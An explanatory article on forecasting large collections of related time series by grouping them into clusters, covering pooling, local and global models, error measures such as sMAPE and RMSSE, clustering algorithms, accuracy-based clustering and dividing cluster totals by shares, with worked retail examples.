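# Forecasting many related time series through clusters

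## What it means to forecast through clusters

Forecasting through clusters is a family of statistical methods for predicting many related time series at once. A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as the weekly sales of one product in one shop. The forecaster sorts the series into groups whose members behave alike, fits a model to each group, and uses that model to forecast each member.

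The need for clusters comes mostly from the number of series. For the public M5 forecasting competition, Walmart supplied the daily sales of 3,049 products in 10 stores, or 30,490 series (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, *The M5 Accuracy competition*, 2020). An analyst who gave each series ten minutes would need about two and a half years of full-time work. Software therefore has to fit the models, but a single series often has little data. A product that has been on sale for two years has been through only two Decembers, and in a small shop it may go unsold on most days. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, treat this as a problem of sample size. They argue that a single series is usually so short that even a simple linear model overfits, meaning that it reproduces the accidents of the past along with the pattern.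 The traditional remedy is to add known patterns by hand, such as seasonality or a holiday effect, but this again takes an analyst's time. Maharaj and Inder (1999), in *Forecasting Time Series from Clusters*, already gave cost as the reason for grouping series before forecasting them.

A unit is one member of the collection, such as one product in one shop, and has its own time series. The series of all the units over the same period make up a panel. A cluster is a group of units that the forecaster treats as similar, whether an algorithm found the group or it already existed as a product category or region. *Forecasting Related Time Series* defines series as related if they follow similar random processes, are statistically dependent on each other, or both. Clustering relies mostly on similarity. For example, two ice creams with the same summer peak can share a seasonal pattern even if a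 good day for one doesn't help predict sales of the other.

A forecaster fits a local model to the history of one series. A global model is a single model fitted to many series together and then applied to each of them. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), the report on the winning entry in the VN2 retail competition, favours a global model because the products differed so much in size and behaviour that separate models would have needed extensive tuning. Montero-Manso and Hyndman place the two approaches at the ends of a range, where local models treat each series as its own cluster and a global model treats all the series as one cluster. Models fitted to clusters of intermediate size fall between them.

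### Group, model, map back

Three shops in one chain might sell an average of 10, 100 and 1,000 items a week but have the same seasonal pattern, so that each sells one and a half times its average in the week before Christmas. The raw series look very different when plotted together. Once the forecaster divides each series by its own average, the three curves coincide apart from noise, and they go into one cluster.

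The simplest way to model the cluster is to add the three series and forecast the sum, which averages 1,110 items a week and should reach 1,665 before Christmas. Each shop needs its own forecast for restocking, so the forecaster divides the total according to each shop's share. The smallest shop accounts for 10 of every 1,110 items, or 0.9%, so its forecast is 15. The other two shops get 150 and 1,500.

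Some methods combine these steps. *Model-based Clustering of Multiple Time Series* proposes estimating the groups and the parameters of each group's model at the same time. In *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity*, Ma, López-Oriona and colleagues (2026) move each series to the cluster whose model best forecasts it on data not used for fitting.

Mapping back looks trivial here because nothing has changed. Suppose instead that a competitor closed eight weeks ago and the smallest shop has sold 20 items a week since. The right forecast for its Christmas week is now 30. The term "cluster-level model" has at least four meanings, and whether the shop's forecast comes close to 30 depends on which one the forecaster meant.

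### Four meanings of a cluster-level model

Forecasting through clusters can mean forecasting the cluster's total and splitting it among the series by their shares. The three shops together now sell 1,120 a week, so the Christmas total is 1,680. With last year's shares, the smallest shop gets 15.1, half of what it will sell. The total includes that shop's growth, but the split gives nine tenths of the increase to the largest shop. More recent shares correct this. Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, forecast the sales of whole store departments and split each forecast by the products' shares over the previous four weeks. In the example, this would give the right answer, 30, on average, but four weeks of sales in a tiny shop are a noisy basis for a share.

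The cluster can also supply only a pattern, which the forecaster applies to each unit's own level. Data from all three shops are used to estimate that Christmas multiplies sales by 1.5. The shop's own last eight weeks give a level of 20 items, so the forecast is 30. When the common pattern is seasonal, it is called a group seasonal index. The change in the shop's level doesn't distort this forecast, but a shop whose Christmas pattern differs from its neighbours' will get a wrong forecast, however well the forecaster knows its level.

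A third possibility is to share parameters across units but apply them to each unit's own history. Exponential smoothing, for example, keeps a running estimate of a series' level and moves it each week by a fixed fraction of the latest error. If the fraction that works best across all three shops is 0.3, the smallest shop's level rises from 10 to 19.4 after eight weeks of sales at 20. Multiplying that level by the shop's own Christmas factor of 1.5 gives a forecast of 29. The other shops affect this forecast only through the shared fraction, not through their size or seasonal pattern.

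Machine-learning work on clusters usually uses this meaning, but with models that have far more parameters. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025), a paper on electricity demand, describes sorting *n* series into *K* clusters, with *K* between 1 and *n*, and training one global model on each cluster. Each model maps a series' past to its future. Two series that share a model still get different forecasts because their pasts differ, so there is no cluster total to divide between them.

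Finally, the units of a cluster may share only the choice of forecasting method. The forecaster finds, say, that seasonal exponential smoothing does best on average over the three shops, and then fits it to each shop separately. The smallest shop's Christmas factor is still estimated from its own few Decembers. *Evaluation of Aggregate and Individual Forecast Method Selection Rules* used 263 series to examine an older question, whether to use one method for a whole collection or pick the best for each series. Picking a method for each series risks overfitting. In the M4 competition, for example, one variety of exponential smoothing beat an automatic procedure that chooses among several varieties, including that one.

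Vangumalli, Nikolopoulos and Litsiou (2021), in *Aggregate selection, individual selection, and cluster selection*, tested the compromise of using one method per cluster on 645 yearly series from an earlier contest, M3. The best single method had an average symmetric percentage error of 16.42%. Using the best method in each of three clusters reduced this to 15.61%, and using four clusters from a different algorithm reduced it to 15.40%. These figures deserve less weight than they seem to, because Vangumalli and colleagues chose each cluster's method after the outcomes were known. Choosing this way cannot raise the error, since the best single method is also available in every cluster. They say they are measuring the maximum potential of the idea, and they cite a 2014 thesis by Teraoka, who chose the methods on separate data and still found that clusters did better.

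### Why pooling helps and why it hurts

Pooling means estimating something from several units' data together. Three of the four meanings of forecasting through clusters involve it directly. The argument for pooling is that one unit's history alone gives a poor estimate.

The three shops show how poor an estimate from one shop's records can be. If customers come independently of one another, a week's sales vary around their mean with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the mean. At its old level of 10 sales a week, the smallest shop should sell 15 in the week before Christmas, give or take about 4. One Christmas therefore gives an estimate of its seasonal factor of 1.5, give or take 0.39, even if its ordinary level is known exactly. The margin is about 0.04 for the largest shop, and also for the three shops combined. The cluster's estimate is therefore about ten times as precise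 as the smallest shop's own, but barely more precise than the largest shop's.

The units may really differ, however. If the smallest shop stands among offices that empty out before the holiday, its true factor might be 1.2. The cluster's factor would stay at 1.5 because the largest shop dominates it, leaving an error of 0.3 that more years of data will not remove. The cluster's factor may still be better when there is little data. After one Christmas, the expected squared error is 0.12 for the shop's own estimate and 0.09 for the cluster's. After two, the shop's own figure falls to 0.06, while the cluster's remains at 0.09. Pooling across units that differ can therefore reduce error if histories are short enough, but it stops helping as they lengthen.

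Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, found a similar pattern in real panels when they compared separate models for each unit with one model for the whole panel, without clusters. For house prices in 362 American metropolitan areas, the separate models were the least accurate of all the methods in more than half the areas, and pooling cut the average squared error by 8% (though the advantage reversed when the predictors were near their usual values). Pooling did less well for 187 categories of consumer prices. Separate models were the least accurate method for 44% of the series, but the pooled model was the least accurate for 40% and the most accurate for 20%. Pooling seems to be particularly risky for units far from the average.

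The most reliable method in both cases was a form of shrinkage, which pulls a unit's noisy estimate partway towards a common value. Pesaran and colleagues used a version called empirical Bayes, which pulls more strongly the less the units appear to differ. It beat the separate models for over 90% of the metropolitan areas and 98% of the price series.

Clustering is another attempt to get the precision of pooling without the error, by pooling only units that resemble each other. Poorly chosen clusters can make forecasts worse than those of one global model, which Ma and colleagues call negative transfer. Similarity may also matter less than the example suggests. Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that a single function can reproduce any set of local forecasts, however different the series, because different histories are different inputs and the function can treat each in its own way. This result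 applies to models with common parameters, but not to a common Christmas factor, which is the same for every shop by construction. It also shows only that such a function exists, and a model of limited size, fitted to limited data, may not come close to it.

### Top-down, bottom-up and middle-out

Product sales add up to department sales, which add up to store sales. An organisation usually wants forecasts at several of these levels, and wants the forecasts to add up in the same way. *Single level approaches*, a section of an online forecasting textbook from OTexts, describes three ways to forecast at one level and derive the forecasts for the others.

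Bottom-up forecasting means forecasting every unit and adding the results. It loses no information about the units, but their series are often noisy and hard to model. Top-down forecasting means forecasting the total and splitting it among the units by shares. It takes a single model, tends to be reliable for the larger aggregates, and is useful when units sell in very small numbers. However, a unit's own seasonal pattern or special events disappear into the total, and the unit forecasts can be biased even when the forecast of the total is not. Middle-out forecasting starts at a level in between, splitting those forecasts to get the levels below and adding them to get the levels above. A cluster is a middle level of this kind when the forecaster splits its total by shares. According to Ma and Fildes, three decades of research have not settled whether top-down or bottom-up is preferable. An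 alternative is reconciliation, which means forecasting every level separately and then adjusting all the forecasts so that they add up.

Top-down, bottom-up and middle-out describe the level at which one forecasts. They are easily confused with local and global, which describe which series the parameters are estimated from. Any combination is possible. The M5 organisers' strongest benchmark was local and bottom-up, with a separate exponential smoothing model for each product in each store. Ma and Fildes's department forecasts were global and middle-out, with one model for 70 series of department sales.

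### Measuring the error

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome. It suits theoretical work and works well for comparing forecasts of a single series, but it is nearly useless across units of different sizes. A 10% miss is 1 item in the smallest shop and 100 in the largest, so the squared errors are 1 and 10,000.

Percentages are the obvious repair. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE, divides each miss by the average of the outcome $y_t$ and the forecast $\hat{y}_t$, over a horizon of $h$ periods:

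$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{h}\sum_{t}\frac{|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{(y_t+\hat{y}_t)/2}$$

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) runs from 0 to 200%. Despite its name, it penalizes forecasts that are too low more than forecasts that are too high by the same amount. If a shop sells 10 items, a forecast of 5 scores 67% and a forecast of 15 scores 40%, though both miss by 5. If the shop sells nothing, any positive forecast scores 200%, whether it was 1 or 1,000. *Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) lists instability near zero among the known faults of such measures, and for that reason adds a scaled measure, which compares the forecast's errors with those of a naive forecast.

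The M5 organisers used a scaled measure with squared errors, the root mean squared scaled error:

$$\text{RMSSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{forecast}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{naive}}}}$$

The numerator is the mean squared error of the forecasts over the 28 days of the test. The denominator is the mean squared error, on past data since the product's first sale, of the naive forecast that tomorrow will equal today. An RMSSE of 1 means errors about as large as the naive forecast's were on that past data, and lower is better. A typical miss of 3 items gives an RMSSE of 0.75 if sales normally change by 4 items from day to day, as does a typical miss of 300 if they normally change by 400.

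The errors are squared so that the best forecast is the mean rather than the median. If a product sells one item on three days out of ten, a forecast of zero every day has the smallest average absolute error, because zero is the median, but a store that relied on it would never stock the product. The mean, 0.3, has the smallest average squared error, and forecasts of the mean also add up to a sensible total. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, cites Kolassa for the general point that different measures reward different forecasts, so it makes little sense to judge one forecast by several measures.

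To get a single score, Makridakis and colleagues weighted each series' RMSSE by its sales in dollars over the last 28 days before the forecast period:

$$\text{WRMSSE} = \sum_i w_i \times \text{RMSSE}_i$$

This is reasonable for a retailer, which loses more from a bad forecast of a big seller, but it can hide bad forecasts for small units. If the three shops charge the same price, the smallest has a weight of 0.9%. If its RMSSE is a very poor 2 and the others score 0.7, the weighted score is still only 0.71. The M5 score also gave equal weight to twelve levels of aggregation, from a single product in one store up to Walmart's total. Forecasts for individual products in individual stores, the units of that panel, therefore made up one twelfth of the score.

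## How series are grouped into clusters

The forecaster first has to define what makes two series alike by choosing how to scale the numbers, how to represent each series, and how to measure the distance between the representations. The next choices are the clustering algorithm and the number of clusters. A choice that suits one use of a cluster can work badly for another, so it helps to know beforehand whether the members will share a total, a seasonal pattern or a model.

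### Putting series on a common scale

The most common distance is the Euclidean one, the square root of the summed squared differences between two series:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t-y_t)^2}$$

Suppose a small shop sells 10, 10, 15 and 5 items in four successive weeks, and a shop ten times its size sells 100, 100, 150 and 50. The distance between the two series is 191. A third shop sells 10 items every week and is only 7 away from the small shop, so the small shop would be grouped with the third shop. If the forecaster first divides each series by its own average, the first two series both become 1, 1, 1.5, 0.5, and the distance between them is zero. The third shop is then 0.71 away from both.

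Many studies standardise instead, subtracting the series' mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Constructing hierarchical time series through clustering* (Zhang, Panagiotelis and Li, 2024) does this before comparing raw series. Standardising removes the height of the peak as well as the size of the shop. A shop that sells 10, 10, 11 and 9 items becomes identical to one that sells 10, 10, 15 and 5. That is a mistake if the cluster will share a Christmas factor, since one shop needs 1.1 and the other 1.5. Standardising also makes the noise in a product with nearly constant sales as large as another product's seasonal peak.

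### What represents a series

The simplest representation is the scaled series itself. Zhang and colleagues compared it with three others: the errors a local model made on past data, 56 summary features of the series, and the same 56 features of the errors. Each feature is a single number, such as the strength of the trend or the correlation between each month and the same month a year earlier.

Features make it easy to compare long series, or series of different lengths, but they can leave out when in the year the peaks occur. Ice cream and soup both have a strong yearly pattern, so they get similar scores for seasonality even though their peaks are six months apart. This may do little harm if the cluster will share a global model, because each product's own history still goes into its forecast. But a seasonal index averaged over the two products would be nearly flat, and useless for both.

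*Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* proposes choosing how to represent each series for clustering based on the forecasting model. For linear regression and neural networks, the forecaster trains a local model on each series and clusters the coefficients. This is less reliable when series have short histories, which give poor coefficients. Decision trees average past outcomes from similar circumstances, so for them the paper proposes comparing the series' input data, giving more weight to the inputs that matter more in a global model.

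### Distances and algorithms

Euclidean distance compares each week in one series with the same week in the other. Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows a point in one series to match several neighbouring points in the other, provided the order stays the same, and uses the matching with the smallest total difference. For example, the series 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 have the same peak one week apart, and their Euclidean distance is 1.41. DTW matches the two opening zeros of the first series to the three opening zeros of the second, so the peaks line up and the distance falls to zero.

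Dynamic time warping (DTW) can match similar patterns that occur at different times, which is useful if the same promotion reaches different shops in different weeks. It is harmful when the timing matters, because a shop that peaks the week before Christmas and one that peaks in the January sales can look identical. *Time-Series Clustering in R Using the dtwclust Package* (Sardá-Espinosa, 2019) describes DTW as particularly popular but says it takes a lot of computation. For two series of 1,000 days, the Euclidean distance takes 1,000 comparisons and plain DTW takes a million. Comparing every pair of the 30,490 series in the M5 competition would require about 465 million distance calculations.

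Euclidean distance works less well for long series because distances between points become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Zhang and colleagues therefore first compressed each representation with principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated numbers with a few combinations of them. They kept enough combinations to account for at least 80% of the variation.

Once the distances are available, k-means is the usual first method to try. It places *k* centres, assigns every series to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The result depends on the initial centres, so analysts normally run the algorithm several times and keep the tightest clusters. Under certain assumptions, k-means has been proven suitable for grouping seasonal patterns. K-medoids is similar but uses an actual member of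 the cluster as the centre instead of an average, which makes it less sensitive to a few extreme series and lets it work with distances such as DTW.

Agglomerative clustering starts with every series in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time until one is left. Under Ward's rule, each merger adds as little as possible to the variance within clusters. The mergers form a tree of nested groups, which the forecaster can cut at any height.

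The evidence suggests that no one combination of representation, distance and algorithm is generally best. Zhang and colleagues tried twelve combinations and used the clusters to form extra subtotals in two collections of series. The best combination was agglomerative clustering on features with Euclidean distance for Australian tourism, and agglomerative clustering on raw series with DTW for American deaths by cause. The differences were also small, with average RMSSE ranging from 0.691 to 0.694 for tourism and from 0.750 to 0.755 for deaths. In *A Benchmark Study on Time Series Clustering*, Javed, Lee and Rizzo likewise found that the accuracy of the methods they tested varied significantly from one dataset to another.

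### How many clusters, if any

A common way to choose the number of clusters is the silhouette width. For each series, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A series with $a=2$ and $b=8$ scores 0.75, and one that lies exactly between two clusters scores 0. The forecaster tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the number with the highest average score.

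The silhouette can't be used to check whether the series should be left as one group, because $b$ doesn't exist when there is only one cluster. This matters because clustering algorithms return clusters whether or not the data contain any. For example, 100 small shops might each sell 10 items in a normal week and have a true Christmas factor of exactly 1.5. Estimated from one Christmas, each shop's factor will be off by about 0.39. If the forecaster runs k-means on these estimates with two clusters, it will split them near the middle, into a "strong Christmas" group averaging about 1.81 and a "weak Christmas" group averaging about 1.19. The variance within clusters falls by 64%, so the groups look real, but every shop's factor is now wrong by 0.31. This is still better than using each shop's own estimate, since the expected squared error is 0.10 instead of 0.15, but pooling all 100 shops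 would have reduced the error almost to zero.

Zhang and colleagues give the same warning about cluster analysis in general, and in their own data the best clusters were not significantly better than many random groupings of the same sizes. A forecaster can guard against spurious clusters by using forecast errors on held-out data to choose the number of clusters, with a single cluster as one of the options.

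### Grouping by forecast accuracy

When the goal is forecasting, the series in a cluster need not look alike. Suppose one product sells 2, 8, 2 and 8 items over four weeks, and another sells 8, 2, 8 and 2. The Euclidean distance between them is 12, while a third product that sells 5 every week is at a distance of only 6 from each. Yet the same rule, that next week's sales will be 10 minus this week's, forecasts all three perfectly.

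López-Oriona, Montero-Manso and Vilar (2023), in *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models*, build clusters on this idea. Their algorithm resembles k-means, but each cluster has a forecasting model where k-means has an average series:

1. Choose the number of clusters, $K$, and the number of past values the models will use. Assign the series to clusters at random.
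2. Fit one global model to the training periods of the series in each cluster.
3. Forecast each series' validation period with all $K$ models, and move the series to the cluster whose model had the smallest average absolute error.
4. Refit the models to the new clusters, and go back to step 3 until the models stop changing or the algorithm reaches a maximum number of rounds.
5. Fit the final models to the training and validation periods together.

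In symbols, series $i$ goes to the cluster

$$k_i=\arg\min_{k}\ \frac{1}{s_i}\sum_{j=1}^{s_i}\left|v_{ij}-F_{ij}^{(k)}\right|$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the $j$-th of the $s_i$ outcomes in its validation period and $F_{ij}^{(k)}$ is the forecast of model $k$. Each comparison involves one series only, so large units can't dominate the assignment. They can still dominate the fitting, because a least-squares model fitted to unscaled data works hardest to reduce the biggest errors.

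Unlike the total distance in k-means, the total error here sometimes rises from one round to the next, because refitting a model to its new members doesn't guarantee better forecasts of their validation periods. The algorithm can even cycle through the same clusters repeatedly. López-Oriona and colleagues therefore stop it after a set number of rounds without improvement and return the best clusters so far.

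They first illustrate the method on pedestrian counts from a street in Melbourne, treating each of 363 days as a separate series of 24 hourly values. Two clusters largely matched the division between weekdays and weekends, and the average error over the last five hours of the day fell from 535 people to 370. However, they had tried several numbers of past hours and examined the one whose clusters best matched this division.

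Simulated data give a cleaner test because the true groups are known. López-Oriona and colleagues generated series from three processes, each with a different linear rule for computing the next value from the last four. They scored the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the clusters match the true groups exactly and about 0 when they match no better than chance. With ten series per process and 50 observations per series, their method scored 0.96, compared with 0.34 for clustering the coefficients of local models and 0.22 for clustering on features.

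The forecasts also improved, with an average absolute error of 0.91, compared with 1.02 for separate models and 1.07 for one global model. With 400 observations, the separate models were about as accurate (0.920 against 0.916), while the global model's error was still 1.08. When each process depended on the last twelve values instead of four, separate models were still much less accurate, even with 1,000 observations. But the method was given the true number of groups and the number of past values each process depended on, which forecasters wouldn't know in practice.

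In a further simulation, the method had to choose both the number of groups and the number of past values, using errors on held-out data. It chose the correct three groups and four past values in only 37% of trials. In another 55%, it chose the right number of past values but four, five or six groups. The extra groups hardly affected the forecasts, since the average error was 0.855 with three groups and between 0.851 and 0.874 with more. Held-out error seems to be a good guide to whether a set of clusters will forecast well, but not to how many kinds of series really exist.

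Most of these simulations computed the validation error on the same data used to fit the models. López-Oriona and colleagues point out that this is acceptable for linear models but risky for flexible ones, which can memorise their data and reach zero error. Separate validation periods avoid the problem but leave less data for everything else. In the twelve-value simulation with 100 observations and ten series per process, the Rand index fell from 0.94 to 0.83.

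### Results on real series

López-Oriona and colleagues then ran tests on ten collections from the M1, M3 and tourism forecasting competitions. They measured accuracy with the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is like RMSSE but uses absolute errors instead of squared ones. For the quarterly M3 series, separate models scored 0.992, one global model 0.812, feature-based clusters 0.794 and accuracy-based clusters 0.761. On six of the seven M1 and M3 collections, accuracy-based clusters reduced the error by 3% to 8% compared with the single global model. They made no difference on the seventh, and reduced the error by about 1% or less on the three tourism collections.

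These gains are probably overstated. For every method, the comparison uses the number of clusters and of past values that gave the lowest error on the test period. If ten settings are equally good and their measured errors scatter by 2%, the best of them will look about 3% better than it is. A single cluster was also among the options, so clustering could never do worse than the global model. López-Oriona and colleagues warn that the error used to form the clusters will understate future errors, and they recommend a separate test period, but the test period here was not separate because it was also used to choose the settings.

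Other results in the same paper count against clustering more directly. In the yearly and monthly tourism data, dividing the series by features or by forecast accuracy did worse than dividing them at random. López-Oriona and colleagues suggest that these series may have behaved differently in the test period than before it, which would have made clusters based on the earlier data less useful. The ranking of methods also depended on the error measure. For yearly tourism, separate models had the worst MASE but by far the best sMAPE, at 22% against 40% for all the others.

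The best evidence that resemblance and forecast accuracy really are different things comes from an experiment that mixed two collections, the yearly M1 series and a miscellaneous group from M3. Clustering on features came closer to recovering the two original collections, with a Rand index of 0.55 against 0.31. It nevertheless forecast worse, with a MASE of 2.09 compared with 1.89 for accuracy-based clusters, and even one global model did better than the feature clusters, at 2.02. (These scores also use the best number of past values for each method.)

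Ma and colleagues deal with the testing problem in their 2026 version of the algorithm. They fit the models on one period, form the clusters and choose their number on a second, and use a third only once, for the final test. They also return a cluster's members to the global model if the cluster's own model forecasts them less accurately on the second period.

The data are road-traffic measurements from the San Francisco Bay Area, and each unit is a whole day of readings from hundreds of sensors. In the first dataset, 180 days of traffic speeds, seven accuracy-based clusters reduced the global model's mean squared error by 18% for forecasts five minutes ahead. K-means on each day's means and standard deviations reduced it by 13%, but this is a fairly weak baseline because it ignores how traffic develops over the day. Random clusters also reduced the error by 7%, which similarity can't explain.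 Part of every method's gain may come from extra training, since each cluster's model starts from the fitted global model and is then trained further. The second dataset, 440 days of lane occupancy, provides better evidence that the grouping itself helped, because seven accuracy-based clusters cut the error by 17% while random clusters gained almost nothing.

The fallback doesn't guarantee that the clustered models will match the global model's accuracy on longer forecasts, because it checks only forecasts one step ahead (ten minutes in the second dataset). With three clusters instead of seven, no cluster fell back to the global model, but the error for forecasts an hour ahead was 12% higher than the global model's.

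### Grouping by known attributes

All the methods described so far need past data. A product that goes on sale tomorrow has no raw values, features or forecast errors, and even the method of Ma and colleagues needs some initial data before it can assign a new series to a cluster. But the retailer already knows the product's category, price and brand.

Ashouri, Shmueli and Sin (2019), in *Tree-based methods for clustering time series using domain-relevant attributes*, use model-based partitioning to cluster series by such attributes. The method first fits one regression to all the series, then checks whether the coefficients differ between series with different attributes. If they do, it splits the series on the attribute that shows the clearest difference, fits a regression to each part, and looks for further splits within the parts. Each group that is not split further is a cluster with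 its own regression.

Suppose 40 shops stand on high streets and have a Christmas factor of 1.6, while ten stand among offices and have a factor of 1.1. A regression on all 50 that weights the shops equally gives a factor of 1.5, which is wrong for every shop. The tree would split on location and recover both factors. It splits only on attributes that change the forecasting model, so shops in the same cluster can differ in other ways. Each cluster also gets a plain description, such as "shops among offices", that a manager can check.

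Standard time-series models are awkward to use inside such a tree, so Ashouri and colleagues use ordinary least squares. In the one-step version, the regression includes trend, seasonality and recent values of the series. The two-step version first builds a tree using only trend and seasonality, then clusters the residuals by their autocorrelation, meaning how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. Attributes guide the splits in both steps.

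They tested the method by forecasting daily page views of Wikipedia articles one day ahead, and compared it with fitting a separate ARIMA model to each series. ARIMA is a standard kind of model that forecasts from a series' own past values and past errors. The tree's forecasts were practically as accurate, and it was significantly faster. In the thesis *Forecasting and Clustering Large Collections of Time Series*, the first author, Ashouri (2019), explains that software has to search numerically for the best ARIMA parameters for every series, whereas least squares has a direct solution. So the case for the tree is its speed and clusters that people can understand, with no gain in accuracy. Forecasting one day ahead is also a lenient test of clusters, since much of the accuracy probably comes from knowing yesterday's views.

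For a new unit, the forecaster follows the branches that match its attributes and uses the regression at the end. A new shop among offices gets the factor of 1.1 before it has sold anything. The forecaster has to get the shop's level from elsewhere, perhaps from floor space or the early sales of similar shops, because the tree doesn't predict whether this particular shop will sell 10 items a week or 1,000, and a regression that uses recent values can't run until there are some. The tree also can't split on an attribute that nobody recorded. If the database doesn't include which shops are among offices, the two kinds stay together unless another attribute happens to separate them.

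The forecaster also has to decide how deep the tree should grow. *Interactive visualization for time series clusters with domain-relevant attributes* (Ashouri, 2022) presents a web tool that lets users change the settings and see how the clusters change, with air-quality stations in Taiwan as the example. The tool helps users explore the data, but choosing the clusters that look most sensible does not replace testing their forecasts.

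### When units change clusters

Clusters are based on how units behaved in the past, and that behaviour may change. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* gives the example of electricity customers who install solar panels, batteries or car chargers. Their demand changes shape, but a method that grouped them once by fixed characteristics will keep forecasting them with their old group. Grouping by attributes doesn't prevent this, because a customer's address and tariff may stay the same when their demand changes.

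One way to detect such changes is to cluster each period separately. *Clustering Dynamic Web Usage Data* (2012) describes this for records of website use, splitting the data into sub-periods such as months and comparing the clusters from each with those from a single clustering of all the data. The adjusted Rand index is convenient for such comparisons because it ignores cluster labels, which need not match between periods. A low score can mean that the units changed, or that there were never real clusters and the algorithm divided the noise differently each time.

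Frequent re-clustering picks up real changes sooner, but it also makes forecasts jump. A shop that sells 20 items a week and lies near the boundary between the two groups above will have a Christmas forecast of 32 items one month and 22 the next, even if nothing about the shop has changed.

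## Dividing a cluster's total forecast among its members

In top-down forecasting, most of the difficulty lies in choosing the shares. If $\hat Y$ is the forecast of the cluster's total and $p_i$ is the share given to unit $i$, the unit's forecast is

$$\hat y_i=p_i\hat Y$$

The shares sum to 1, so the unit forecasts add up to the total.

### Four ways to set a share

Suppose a cluster consists of a new green tea and two older blends. The green tea is taking customers from the blends, while the cluster's total sales stay at 1,000 packets a quarter, except at Christmas, when they double.

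| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Christmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green tea | 40 | 60 | 80 | 200 |
| Each older blend | 480 | 470 | 460 | 900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Green tea's share | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |

In the next quarter the total will return to 1,000 and the green tea's share will reach 12%, but the forecaster doesn't know this yet.

One option is the average of past shares, which gives each of the $T$ past periods the same weight:

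$$p_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{y_{i,t}}{Y_t}$$

For the green tea this is 7%. The ratio of past averages divides the unit's total sales by the cluster's:

$$p_i=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}y_{i,t}}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}Y_t}$$

This gives 380 out of 5,000, or 7.6%. The ratio is higher than the average of shares only because the Christmas quarter, which counts double, came last. If it had come first, with the same four shares in the same order, the ratio would have been 6.4%. The ratio is usually safer when sales are low, because the average of shares gives the same weight to a week in which the cluster sells two packets as to a week in which it sells 200. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) uses the ratio over the whole training period.

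Shares from a recent window use the same ratio but add up only the last $w$ periods:

$$p_i=\frac{\sum_{t=T-w+1}^{T}y_{i,t}}{\sum_{t=T-w+1}^{T}Y_t}$$

The last two quarters give 9.3%, and the last quarter alone gives 10%. A short window follows growth more closely but contains fewer sales. If a unit makes up a steady 10% of a cluster selling 20 items a week, and customers choose independently, its share measured over a year will typically be off by 0.9 percentage points. Measured over four weeks, it will typically be off by 3.4 points, a third of the share itself. A four-week window like Ma and Fildes's therefore makes sense if shares move quickly or the units sell a lot.

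The remaining option is to forecast every unit separately and take the shares from those forecasts. If $f_i$ is the separate forecast of unit $i$, then

$$p_i=\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}$$

Suppose the unit models remove the Christmas doubling and carry forward half of the latest quarterly change. They forecast 110 packets of green tea and 445 of each older blend, so green tea's share is 11%.

With a forecast of 950 for the total, the methods give these results:

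| Source of the share | Share | Forecast for green tea |
|---|---|---|
| Average of past shares | 7.0% | 66.5 |
| Ratio of past averages | 7.6% | 72.2 |
| Last two quarters | 9.3% | 88.7 |
| Last quarter | 10.0% | 95.0 |
| Separate forecasts | 11.0% | 104.5 |
| Actual sales | 12.0% | 120 |

Forecast shares need a model for every unit, which loses much of the work saved by clustering. Their advantage is that a ratio cancels any percentage error the unit forecasts have in common. If all three unit models omit the effect of a coming holiday and forecast 20% too little, the shares are unaffected, and the model of the total may still include the effect. Reconciliation also combines forecasts from several levels, and *Billions-Scale Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) proves that in a strict tree it approaches division by shares as the top level is given more and more weight.

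When there are several levels, the forecaster can compute each series' share of the level just above and multiply the shares together. If tea has 30% of forecast drink sales and the green tea has 11% of forecast tea sales, the green tea gets 3.3% of the forecast for drinks. *Hierarchical forecasting for aggregated curves* (2023) also does this with historical shares, assuming that shares are more accurate when the two series are close together in the hierarchy. However, if each share is a ratio of past averages over the same period, the intermediate totals cancel and the result is the same as dividing the top-level forecast directly.

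### Errors in the total and errors in the share

Let $Y$ be the actual total and $s_i$ the unit's true share of it, so that the unit sells $s_iY$. Adding and subtracting $p_iY$ splits the unit's error, actual minus forecast, into two parts:

$$s_iY-p_i\hat Y=p_i(Y-\hat Y)+(s_i-p_i)Y$$

The first term is the share used times the error in the total, and the second is the error in the share times the actual total. If the forecaster uses last quarter's share for the green tea, the error in the total contributes 0.10 × 50 = 5 packets and the error in the share contributes 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, for a combined error of 25 packets. A perfect forecast of the total would remove only 5 packets of that error.

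Each older blend was forecast to have 45% of sales but has 44%. The error in the total makes its forecast 22.5 packets too low and the error in the share makes it 10 too high, so the forecast is 12.5 packets too low. Across the three teas, the share errors are 20, −10 and −10 packets, which add up to zero, so a forecaster who checks only the cluster's total will never notice them. They matter most for the tea with the smallest sales, since 20 packets is 17% of the green tea's sales while 10 packets is about 2% of an older blend's.

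The two parts of the error can also offset each other within a unit. If the forecast of the total had been 1,200, the green tea's forecast would have been exactly right at 120, and a better model of the total would have made it worse. Recording the two parts separately is worthwhile because the forecaster may otherwise try to improve the wrong one.

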